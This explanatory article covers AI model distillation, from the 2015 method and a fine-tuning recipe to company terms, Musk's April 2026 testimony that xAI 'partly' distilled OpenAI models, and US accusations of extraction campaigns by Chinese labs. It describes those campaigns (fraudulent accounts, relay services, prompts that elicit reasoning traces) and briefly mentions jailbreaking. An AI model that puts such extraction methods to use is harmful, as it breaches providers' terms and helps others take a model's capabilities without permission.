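# Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI models, and the US accusations that Chinese labs did the same

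## How one company trains a model on another's answers

In machine learning, distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Most distillation is uncontroversial, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, in which a company uses the outputs of someone else's model to build a competitor, although the owner's terms of use forbid it.

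In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained to Congress that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies were distilling American models. The White House and three US security agencies later made the same accusation. But on 30 April 2026 Elon Musk testified that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. xAI competes with OpenAI as a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, so the accusation seemed to apply to an American company too.

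### The original method

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move the abilities of a large model, or of several, into a small one that costs less to run. Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that they had image and speech recognition in mind rather than the large language models behind today's chatbots. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

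Take a model that labels photographs. For each possible label *i* it computes a raw score z_i, and it then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. If the photograph shows a dog and the teacher's scores are 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "teapot", the rounded probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2.

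A human labeller would have written only "dog", which amounts to a probability of 1 for the dog and 0 for everything else. The teacher's probabilities also show that "wolf" is a far better wrong answer than "teapot", so the student can learn something about wolves from a photograph of a dog. Raising the temperature keeps the labels in the same order but makes the small probabilities large enough to matter in training. The teapot's share, for example, rises from under 2% to 9%. The engineers then adjust the student until its own probabilities p_i, softened at the same temperature, come close to the teacher's q_i, which they do by minimising −Σ_i q_i log p_i.

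### Distillation when all you have is text

All this requires the teacher's scores, which a company has when it distils its own model. An outsider usually does not have them, because it reaches the model through an API, the paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The API normally returns only the finished text, without the other candidate words and their probabilities.

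What remains is a cruder procedure, and it is the one at issue in the accusations. The outsider collects the teacher's answers and uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, the training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the answer's *t*-th token (a word or a piece of one), and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. At each position, the training software checks the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while 0.9 adds only 0.11. Lowering the total over thousands of answers makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. A company can recover some of the lost ranking by paying to run the same prompt through the teacher many times, with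 settings that sometimes select a lower-ranked token.

Companies also use the second formula to fine-tune models on answers written by people. The training counts as distillation only if the answers came from another model, which would appear in the company's records but not in the formula.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) carried out the whole procedure on a small scale to test defences against it. Both models came from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, had about twice as many parameters as the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Jiang treated the teacher as if it were a commercial model behind an API.

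The first step is to choose prompts, which largely determine the abilities the student will pick up. Jiang used 10,000: 3,000 competition mathematics problems, 3,000 Python programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as summaries and creative writing. Jiang then collected the teacher's answers, one per prompt and each at most 4,096 tokens long. Jiang says a few thousand queries to a commercial API cost tens of dollars, and that the provider cannot tell such queries from legitimate ones.

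The next step is filtering the answers, which Jiang skipped on purpose to model the least sophisticated copier. A more careful copier would ask each question several times and combine the answers, or throw out the wrong ones. Wrong answers are fairly easy to find in mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, but much harder to find in essays. The last step is training. Jiang trained the student model in three passes over the collected answers and, to keep the cost down, adjusted a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model.

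People in the field distinguish a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before its final answer, from the answer itself, and one of Jiang's results shows why. The student trained on the teacher's full responses solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems, while a student trained on only the final answers solved 31.4%. Removing the working did not hurt programming performance, presumably because a program already contains its working. Because the comparison is between two students, it measures the effect of including the working, not the effect of distillation as a whole. Jiang had also switched off the teacher's separate "thinking" mode, so the working was the derivation inside an ordinary answer, not the much longer trace that a dedicated reasoning model can produce.

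During distillation, the teacher's parameters, probably a file of several terabytes for a leading model, stay on the owner's machines, and a thief who wanted them would have to break in. Toner describes distillation as one part of a longer training process, used to speed up or skip certain stages. Jiang's student was already a capable model before it was trained on any of the teacher's answers. How much a frontier lab could gain from distillation is disputed.

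### Four uses of a rival's model

A company that buys access to a rival's model can use it to develop its own models in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

A company can test its own model against a rival's by putting the same questions to both and comparing the results. It can have the rival's model grade or filter training data, for instance by judging which of two draft answers is better or which documents are worth keeping. It can also train on the rival model's answers and, where it can get them, its reasoning traces.

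Whether each of these counts as distillation depends on the definition. Under a narrow definition, the student must train on text that the teacher wrote. Toner's broader definition requires only that developers use the teacher's outputs, including grades, to improve a less advanced model.

| Use of the rival's model | What enters the student's training | Distillation, narrowly? | Distillation, broadly? |
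|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own model against it | Nothing | No | No |
| Grading or filtering training data | Its judgements, but none of its writing | No | Yes |
| Training on its answers | The answers | Yes | Yes |
| Training on its reasoning traces | The working as well | Yes | Yes |

Using a rival's model as a grader is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. If a rival's model supplies the scores, it may shape the student considerably, even though the student never trains on its text. A rival's model that only filters spam from web pages has little effect on the student. Toner lists AI-generated rankings and ratings among the normal ingredients of frontier training data.

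Testing can also turn into distillation. A company that tests a rival's model with ten thousand questions can later train its own model on the answers. The rival sees the same queries whether or not the company does this. The word "validate", which Musk used in his testimony, could describe testing or grading at least as naturally as training on answers.

### Distillation that is allowed

In the simplest case, a lab distils its own larger model into a smaller one. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers a faster and cheaper option, and it needs no one else's permission.

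Toner told the senators that outside researchers commonly distil the big companies' models, and that people largely regard this as legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. But Jiang cites some of the best-known academic projects, including Vicuna and Stanford University's Alpaca, as proof that the threat to the companies is real. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that their restrictions on researchers and other users varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

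An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it can read its scores, and so can use even the original 2015 method. Whether they may train another model on its outputs depends on the licence. Some licences allow this, but others don't. xAI released the parameters of Grok 2, an earlier version of its chatbot's model, under a licence that forbids using the model's outputs to train or improve any general-purpose AI model, except to modify or fine-tune Grok 2 itself.

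### What the companies' terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all sell access to their models and forbid customers from using that access to build competing models, though their exact restrictions differ.

OpenAI has separate contracts for individuals and businesses. The one for individuals, *Terms of Use* (2026), prohibits using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. It also prohibits extracting output automatically, which rules out collecting answers for training at any useful scale. It lists no exceptions.

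The Services Agreement, OpenAI's contract for businesses, governs the API. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI forbade customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers could train a model whose main purpose was to classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell it, and they could use output to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service. Neither exception would cover a rival chatbot. Under the heading of reverse engineering, OpenAI separately banned "model extraction or stealing attacks". It also banned trading in API keys, getting round usage limits and using the service outside supported countries.

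The May 2025 version also raised the potential damages for breaching these restrictions. Normally neither side could claim lost profits from the other, but OpenAI made an exception for such breaches. Damages were still capped at the customer's last twelve months of payments, unless the customer had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An updated agreement replaced this version on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

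Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a broader ban. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, prohibit customers from using the service to build any competing product or service, and give training competing AI models as an example. Customers also may not help a third party do so. The only exception is with Anthropic's express approval.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March, prohibits developers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying models or data. The terms list no exceptions to either ban.

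The company behind Grok, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, has the strictest rule of the four. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated 27 October, forbid customers to use output to train any AI system, competing or not, unless their order form expressly permits it. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026), which covers all users, also forbids distilling outputs or using them to develop models or products that compete with the company "directly or indirectly", and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers bind them to that policy. A version of xAI's *Terms of Service* dated 10 April 2026, twenty days before Musk testified, already barred consumers from distilling its service or using its output to develop competing models.

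The companies' terms restrict different activities. SpaceXSI forbids business customers to *train* on output, OpenAI and Google forbid the use of their services or output to *develop* a competing model, and Anthropic forbids customers to *build* a competing product. Developing a model involves much more than training it. On an ordinary reading, a lab that had a rival's model grade its training data would be using output to develop a competitor, and even systematic testing might qualify. If so, a company could break OpenAI's terms without distilling anything in the narrow sense, and the defence that it used the model only for testing would be weaker under the contract than as a technical answer to the charge of distillation.

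None of the four companies bases its ban on owning the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all assign the output to the customer, Anthropic on condition that the customer keeps to its terms, and Google says it will not claim ownership. Each ban relies on the customer's promise not to use the output in one particular way. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such a promise, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) questions whether it means much.

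## What Musk said under oath and what he left open

Musk made the admission in a lawsuit unrelated to distillation or OpenAI's terms of use. He founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman (its chief executive) and Brockman (its president), and that November he added Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, as a defendant. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. The Verge (2026) reported that he wanted the court to remove both men and to stop OpenAI operating as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He also wanted up to $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit.

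OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep the company a nonprofit forever. They also argued, Fortune (2026) reported, that Musk was suing to undercut OpenAI and help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023. That argument allowed them to question Musk about xAI in cross-examination. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, also brought up xAI because Musk was faulting OpenAI for things his own company did. Under Savitt's questioning, Musk agreed that his companies were all for-profit, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). When Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, Musk said, "No, but it will."

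Savitt presumably asked about distillation for the same reasons. If xAI had built its product partly on OpenAI's, Musk would look less like a wronged donor and more like a rival.

Musk lost on 18 May because the jury found that he had sued too late. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations and did not decide the allegations. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

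The trial produced only a few sentences of testimony about whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither the judge nor the jury had to decide whether it had, or whether it was allowed to.

### The exchange of 30 April

Musk was on the stand for more than seven hours over three days, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). The questions about distillation came on the third day and probably took less than a minute. Local News Matters' long account of that day's cross-examination omits them. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* has the fullest version of the exchange, given "as best as WIRED could capture it".

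Savitt first asked whether Musk knew what distillation was. Musk said it meant using "one AI model to train another AI model". Savitt asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI, and Musk replied that generally all the AI companies did. When Savitt took this as a yes, Musk said, "Partly." Savitt then asked more broadly whether OpenAI's technology had played any part in developing xAI. Musk answered, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

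The court did not stream the trial's audio until the following week, and it prohibited recording even then, so the published quotes come from notes reporters took in the courtroom, and they differ slightly. In the New York Times version, which TechRound quotes, Savitt asked whether xAI had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI, and Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." WIRED's version has "do that", added in brackets, instead of "distill". It also includes the word "all", which makes the sentence a claim about every AI company rather than a looser one about the industry. Both versions include "partly", Musk's only word in the exchange specifically about xAI.

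The reports also differ, more importantly, on how the remark about validation fits in. WIRED presents it as the answer to a new and broader question. TechRound, summarising Reuters, says that Musk made it "later". A comment piece, *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company*, relays The Verge's account and presents the remark as Musk explaining himself. If he was explaining "partly", he may have meant that xAI used OpenAI's models only to check its own, which would be a much smaller admission. If WIRED has the order right, he had already conceded some training before Savitt asked about development in general. WIRED's version seems more reliable, since it gives both questions and is consistent with Reuters' "later".

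Some headlines went further than the testimony. TechCrunch's was *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, and The Verge likewise reported that Musk confirmed xAI used OpenAI's models "to train Grok". None of the answers reporters quoted mentions Grok. The inference is natural because Grok is xAI's chatbot, but labs train many models they never release. Semafor kept closer to the testimony, reporting that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent".

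### How much "partly" concedes

Musk had just defined distillation as using one model to train another when Savitt asked whether xAI had done "that". Testing a model against a rival's does not fit that definition, so if Musk was answering the question he was asked, he conceded that xAI had made some use of OpenAI's models in training.

Musk's definition of distillation, like Toner's broad one, is loose enough to cover a company that uses a rival's model only as a grader, so he did not necessarily concede that xAI had trained on text that OpenAI's models wrote. "Partly" could mean anything from using an OpenAI model to score or filter some of xAI's training data to training a flagship model on a very large number of OpenAI's answers.

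Musk's word "validate" is ambiguous. Engineers usually use "validation" to mean checking a model during development on examples kept out of its training, for instance to choose between two versions. If Musk meant that kind of checking, his remark is fair, since WIRED notes that American labs have used each other's models to test progress and assess safety. But people also speak loosely of one model validating another's answers, and they may mean grading training data.

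The remark was also an odd answer to Savitt's question. Savitt asked about any use of OpenAI's technology "to develop xAI", and Musk neither said no nor limited the use to validation. Savitt may have chosen the word "develop" deliberately, because it appears in OpenAI's terms, which even testing might breach.

Some parts of Musk's testimony are more credible than others. His answer of "partly" is fairly strong evidence that xAI distilled OpenAI's models in some way, because he was under oath and had good reason to say no if he honestly could. The admission helped the other side's lawyer, and xAI's own terms already forbade consumers to do the same thing to Grok.

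Musk's testimony is weaker evidence about the details, because he was an imprecise witness. He testified that he had personally given several Teslas to individuals at OpenAI, although both sides had already agreed that the cars were a donation to the company. He had once claimed in a post that he donated about $100 million, when the figure was $38 million. He also runs several companies and may not know what went into a particular set of training examples at one of them.

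His claim about other AI companies is even weaker, because he has no inside knowledge of them and had reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal. TechCrunch reported that tech workers had widely assumed that American labs distilled each other's models to avoid falling behind. But that assumption, even when a competitor repeats it, is not much evidence against any particular lab.

### The missing details

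The significance of Musk's admission depends on details he did not give: which OpenAI models xAI used, which of its own models it trained, how much data was involved, when this happened and how xAI got access.

The most obvious gap in Musk's testimony is how much xAI distilled. Distillation on the scale of Jiang's experiment is cheap, so "partly" could mean a small trial that an engineer ran in an afternoon and abandoned, or it could mean that distillation was a main ingredient of Grok. The admission would show that a frontier lab found distillation worth relying on only if the second reading is right. Musk testified that xAI was the smallest of the AI players, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese models. A lab in that position has more reason to learn from its rivals than the leader does, which makes heavy use more plausible but doesn't establish it.

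The timing also matters. Any help from OpenAI's models in 2023, when xAI was a new company building its first chatbot, might have had little effect on the Grok of 2026, while use in the months before the trial would be directly relevant to how xAI keeps up.

Whether xAI broke a contract depends partly on how it got OpenAI's outputs. If its staff opened an OpenAI account, they accepted OpenAI's terms. If they instead downloaded a collection of ChatGPT answers that somebody else had put online, xAI may have promised OpenAI nothing about those answers, and OpenAI's complaint would be mainly against whoever collected them. xAI could also have used a relay service, which resells access to a model and hides who the user is, but nothing Musk said suggests that it did.

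An episode from 2023 shows how hard these routes can be to tell apart. That December, shortly after xAI released Grok, a user posted a screenshot in which the chatbot refused a request, saying it would violate OpenAI's use policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some up while training Grok on web data. He said that the problem was rare, that future versions would not have it, and that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

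This is a plausible explanation. By late 2023 people had pasted a lot of ChatGPT text into public web pages, including its refusals, and a model trained to predict web text would learn some of it. This affects the model in the same way as a very small amount of distillation, but the company has not chosen a teacher model or sent it any prompts. If this is all Musk meant by "partly", he admitted almost nothing. It would also explain his claim that all the AI companies do it, since they all train on the web.

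A less innocent possibility is that the chatbot was fine-tuned on text written by OpenAI's models. Developers usually teach a model when and how to refuse during fine-tuning, not while it is learning from the web. In 2023 it was easy to find sets of fine-tuning examples written by OpenAI's models, including the one Stanford researchers used to build Alpaca. A chatbot fine-tuned on such a set might well pick up refusals that mention OpenAI. The screenshot isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but xAI's training records could settle it.

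Musk's testimony does not fit the accidental explanation well, but it does not rule it out. He spoke of *using* one model to train another, and of standard practice, which sounds like something companies do on purpose. But neither Savitt nor Musk mentioned the 2023 episode in the exchange WIRED reported.

A California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they included in training their models could provide an answer. xAI has been fighting the law, but a district court refused to block it for xAI, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. xAI may have reasons to resist that are unrelated to OpenAI, since AI companies tend to guard the make-up of their training data closely. A general summary of training data might not name OpenAI's models even if xAI had used them. Still, a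 disclosure that separated web text from text generated by other companies' models would narrow down "partly" more than anything Musk said in court.

### OpenAI's reaction, and xAI's own complaints

Neither OpenAI nor xAI immediately responded to WIRED's request for comment on the testimony. In court, OpenAI had used the admission as part of its attack on Musk's motives. It makes the same attack on a web page about the dispute, attributing his lawsuits to jealousy, regret at having left and "a desire to derail a competing AI company".

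The admission complicated OpenAI's campaign against distillation. OpenAI's February memo to Congress had presented the problem as China "appropriating and repackaging American innovation". But Musk conceded under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that xAI, an American lab, had done at least some of the same thing.

On paper, OpenAI has remedies against a customer that breaks its terms. It can close the customer's accounts, or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit would be the surest way to find out what "partly" meant, because xAI would have to hand over relevant records and its engineers could be questioned under oath. It would also be risky for OpenAI. xAI's lawyers could ask what OpenAI had done with its rivals' models, and there is a history to ask about: in August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its Claude coding models, alleging a breach of Anthropic's terms. (Anthropic has since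 cut off xAI as well.)

xAI has also been on the accusing side. Yusuf Mahmood, in testimony to Congress, listed it among the American companies that have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. That is a second-hand report of xAI's position, but it fits the ban in xAI's own terms. Musk himself had gone the other way in February, when he attacked Anthropic after it complained about Chinese distillation.

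xAI had a grievance against OpenAI too, in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. It alleged that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal such secrets. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show this, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed the following month, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The case concerned an employee's alleged theft rather than distillation, and its dismissal does not bear on whether xAI could lawfully train on OpenAI's answers.

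A company can consistently object to the theft of its confidential information while thinking it fair to learn from answers that a rival sells. xAI's ban on distilling Grok is harder to reconcile with Musk's defence that everyone distils everyone. The two are compatible if he sees distillation as ordinary competition, which each company may try and each may try to prevent. Semafor suggested that he might also feel entitled to use ChatGPT in particular because he helped to start OpenAI as a nonprofit and believes that its leaders stole it. On that view, Musk could excuse xAI without excusing DeepSeek or anyone else.

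## OpenAI's complaint to Congress and the accusations that followed

American suspicions about Chinese distillation go back to January 2025, fifteen months before Musk testified. That month DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. According to Just Security, it was widely described as a Sputnik moment for American AI. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million. That was tiny by the standards of American frontier labs, and people wondered whether DeepSeek had had help.

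### The first suspicions, and DeepSeek's answer

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This could have come from distillation or from training on ChatGPT text on the public web. Such web text could also explain the 2023 screenshot of Grok citing OpenAI's policy.

After R1's release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2026). Both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but neither he nor the companies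 published that evidence. When DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers claimed that the new version had learned from Google's Gemini, citing similar word choices.

DeepSeek partly answered the accusations in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 with the reviewers' comments and the company's replies. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that some of the web pages V3 trained on contained a lot of text written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. But it said it had not deliberately added such text in the last stage of V3's initial training. xAI's Igor Babuschkin had given essentially the same explanation for Grok.

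Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the reviewers, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed to, because other labs had since got good results with its published recipe, which relies mainly on reinforcement learning. Those results are decent evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 without doing so, but they don't show that it did.

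The denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek could have used those models as graders, or Anthropic's models for any purpose, without contradicting it. Mahmood's *Written Testimony* to the House's China committee called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek had described using "external data" to improve it. But "external data" could mean almost anything, so DeepSeek's description is not an admission that it took data from OpenAI.

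### OpenAI's letter of 12 February 2026

OpenAI put its complaint in writing a year later, in a letter to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences. By then DeepSeek was working on R1's successor.

OpenAI said its internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were selling access to OpenAI's services.

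The complaint went beyond DeepSeek. OpenAI told the committee that most of the distillation it saw came from China, and that some occasionally came from Russia. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI also described other Chinese AI companies and university labs using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. This is a weaker claim than saying that anyone had built a competitor that way.

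Masked traffic shows that the user was breaking OpenAI's rules, but not which ones. OpenAI does not allow its services to be used in China, so a DeepSeek engineer who only wanted ChatGPT's help with a bug would also have had to hide. The code for automatic collection is stronger evidence of distillation, because an engineer who wants help with a bug does not usually need thousands of answers, but the same code would work for testing as well as for training.

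OpenAI may well have had better evidence than it gave, such as the prompts themselves. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the letter, and that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded. Without waiting for more evidence, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said that the Chinese had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", treating a suspicion from 2025 as fact.

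### Google's and Anthropic's reports

Google's threat intelligence group published a report on the same day as OpenAI's letter. It described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in which people tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese lab, although Toner and Mahmood both count it among the companies that have accused Chinese firms. The report is good evidence of attempts to distil Gemini but does little to show who made them.

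Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the labs gained access through relay services.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it identified the lab |
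|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Account data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and multi-step tasks using software tools | Account data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and multi-step tasks using software tools | Account and network data, with timing that matched MiniMax's product plans |

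DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs and the main target of OpenAI's letter, accounts for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths, so the total mostly reflects MiniMax's traffic, even when it is quoted in arguments about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share still isn't trivial, since it is fifteen times the number of answers that Jiang used to train a student model.

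Anthropic's description of the DeepSeek traffic also gives unusual detail on how a lab uses a rival's model. Some prompts asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a given answer, which would give DeepSeek reasoning traces to train on. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide scores for reinforcement learning. A lab that used Claude only for grading could truthfully say that it had not trained on Claude's writing.

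The MiniMax case is the strongest of the three. Anthropic says it caught the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company using Claude for office work would be unlikely to send millions of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, timed to its own upcoming launch, though it might also upgrade quickly.

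Anthropic's totals could include some ordinary use. It said that the relay services mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and that one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, but it has not published how it told the two kinds of traffic apart. It wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it only described that evidence, giving totals, methods of attribution and one approximate prompt. Outsiders cannot check the logs. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports the US export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China and argued for them in the same post.

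Still, those grounds don't seem enough to dismiss the report. Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also made specific accusations against named competitors, who could have contradicted them, but none of the three did when Fox News asked for comment for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify how much the labs had gained. "What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale," he said. The logs are much better evidence of that scale than of any claim about the resulting models.

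### The White House and Alibaba

On 23 April, a week before Musk's admission, the US government made the same accusation. In a memo to government departments, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the United States had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He attributed them to foreign entities "principally based in China", according to Reuters' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology, FT reports* (2026). According to Asia Times, he said these entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

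Kratsios also wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" matters because a model can match another on popular tests and still be worse at real work.

The memo's accusation was general, but a State Department cable soon afterwards named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. Anthropic had named the same three labs in February, and "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" is close to its figure of 24,000. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it is hard to tell from the public record whether the White House had confirmed Anthropic's findings or was repeating them.

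Anthropic made its next and largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two most senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story AsiaOne published as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

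If these figures are right, Alibaba collected more exchanges in 45 days than Anthropic had counted in February for the other three labs combined. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. This helps to explain why Anthropic's case depends on linking accounts to one another, and therefore on network and payment data that only Anthropic and its partners can see. The campaign began the day before Kratsios published his memo and continued for six weeks afterward, so the White House's warning evidently did not deter the operators.

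In July, American officials accused Moonshot of intellectual property theft over its newest model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations instead. The two explanations are compatible, since a lab can invent a better training method and also train its model on a rival's answers.

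### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed case on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded.

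The agencies said that the companies combined several ways to get access, including relay services (which they call "transfer stations"), cloud providers and shared premium subscriptions. They also described what each company had allegedly taken. They said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the earlier Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Z.AI had allegedly used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

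xAI appears in the advisory as a victim. The agencies list Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, and Grok Code Fast-1, a cheaper model for programming, among those that Moonshot used. They published this four months after Musk's admission.

#### Checking the dates

The agencies claim that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and updated R1 on 28 May 2025. Most of the twelve came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, and several came out too late even for the update.

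| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Before R1? | Before R1's May 2025 update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
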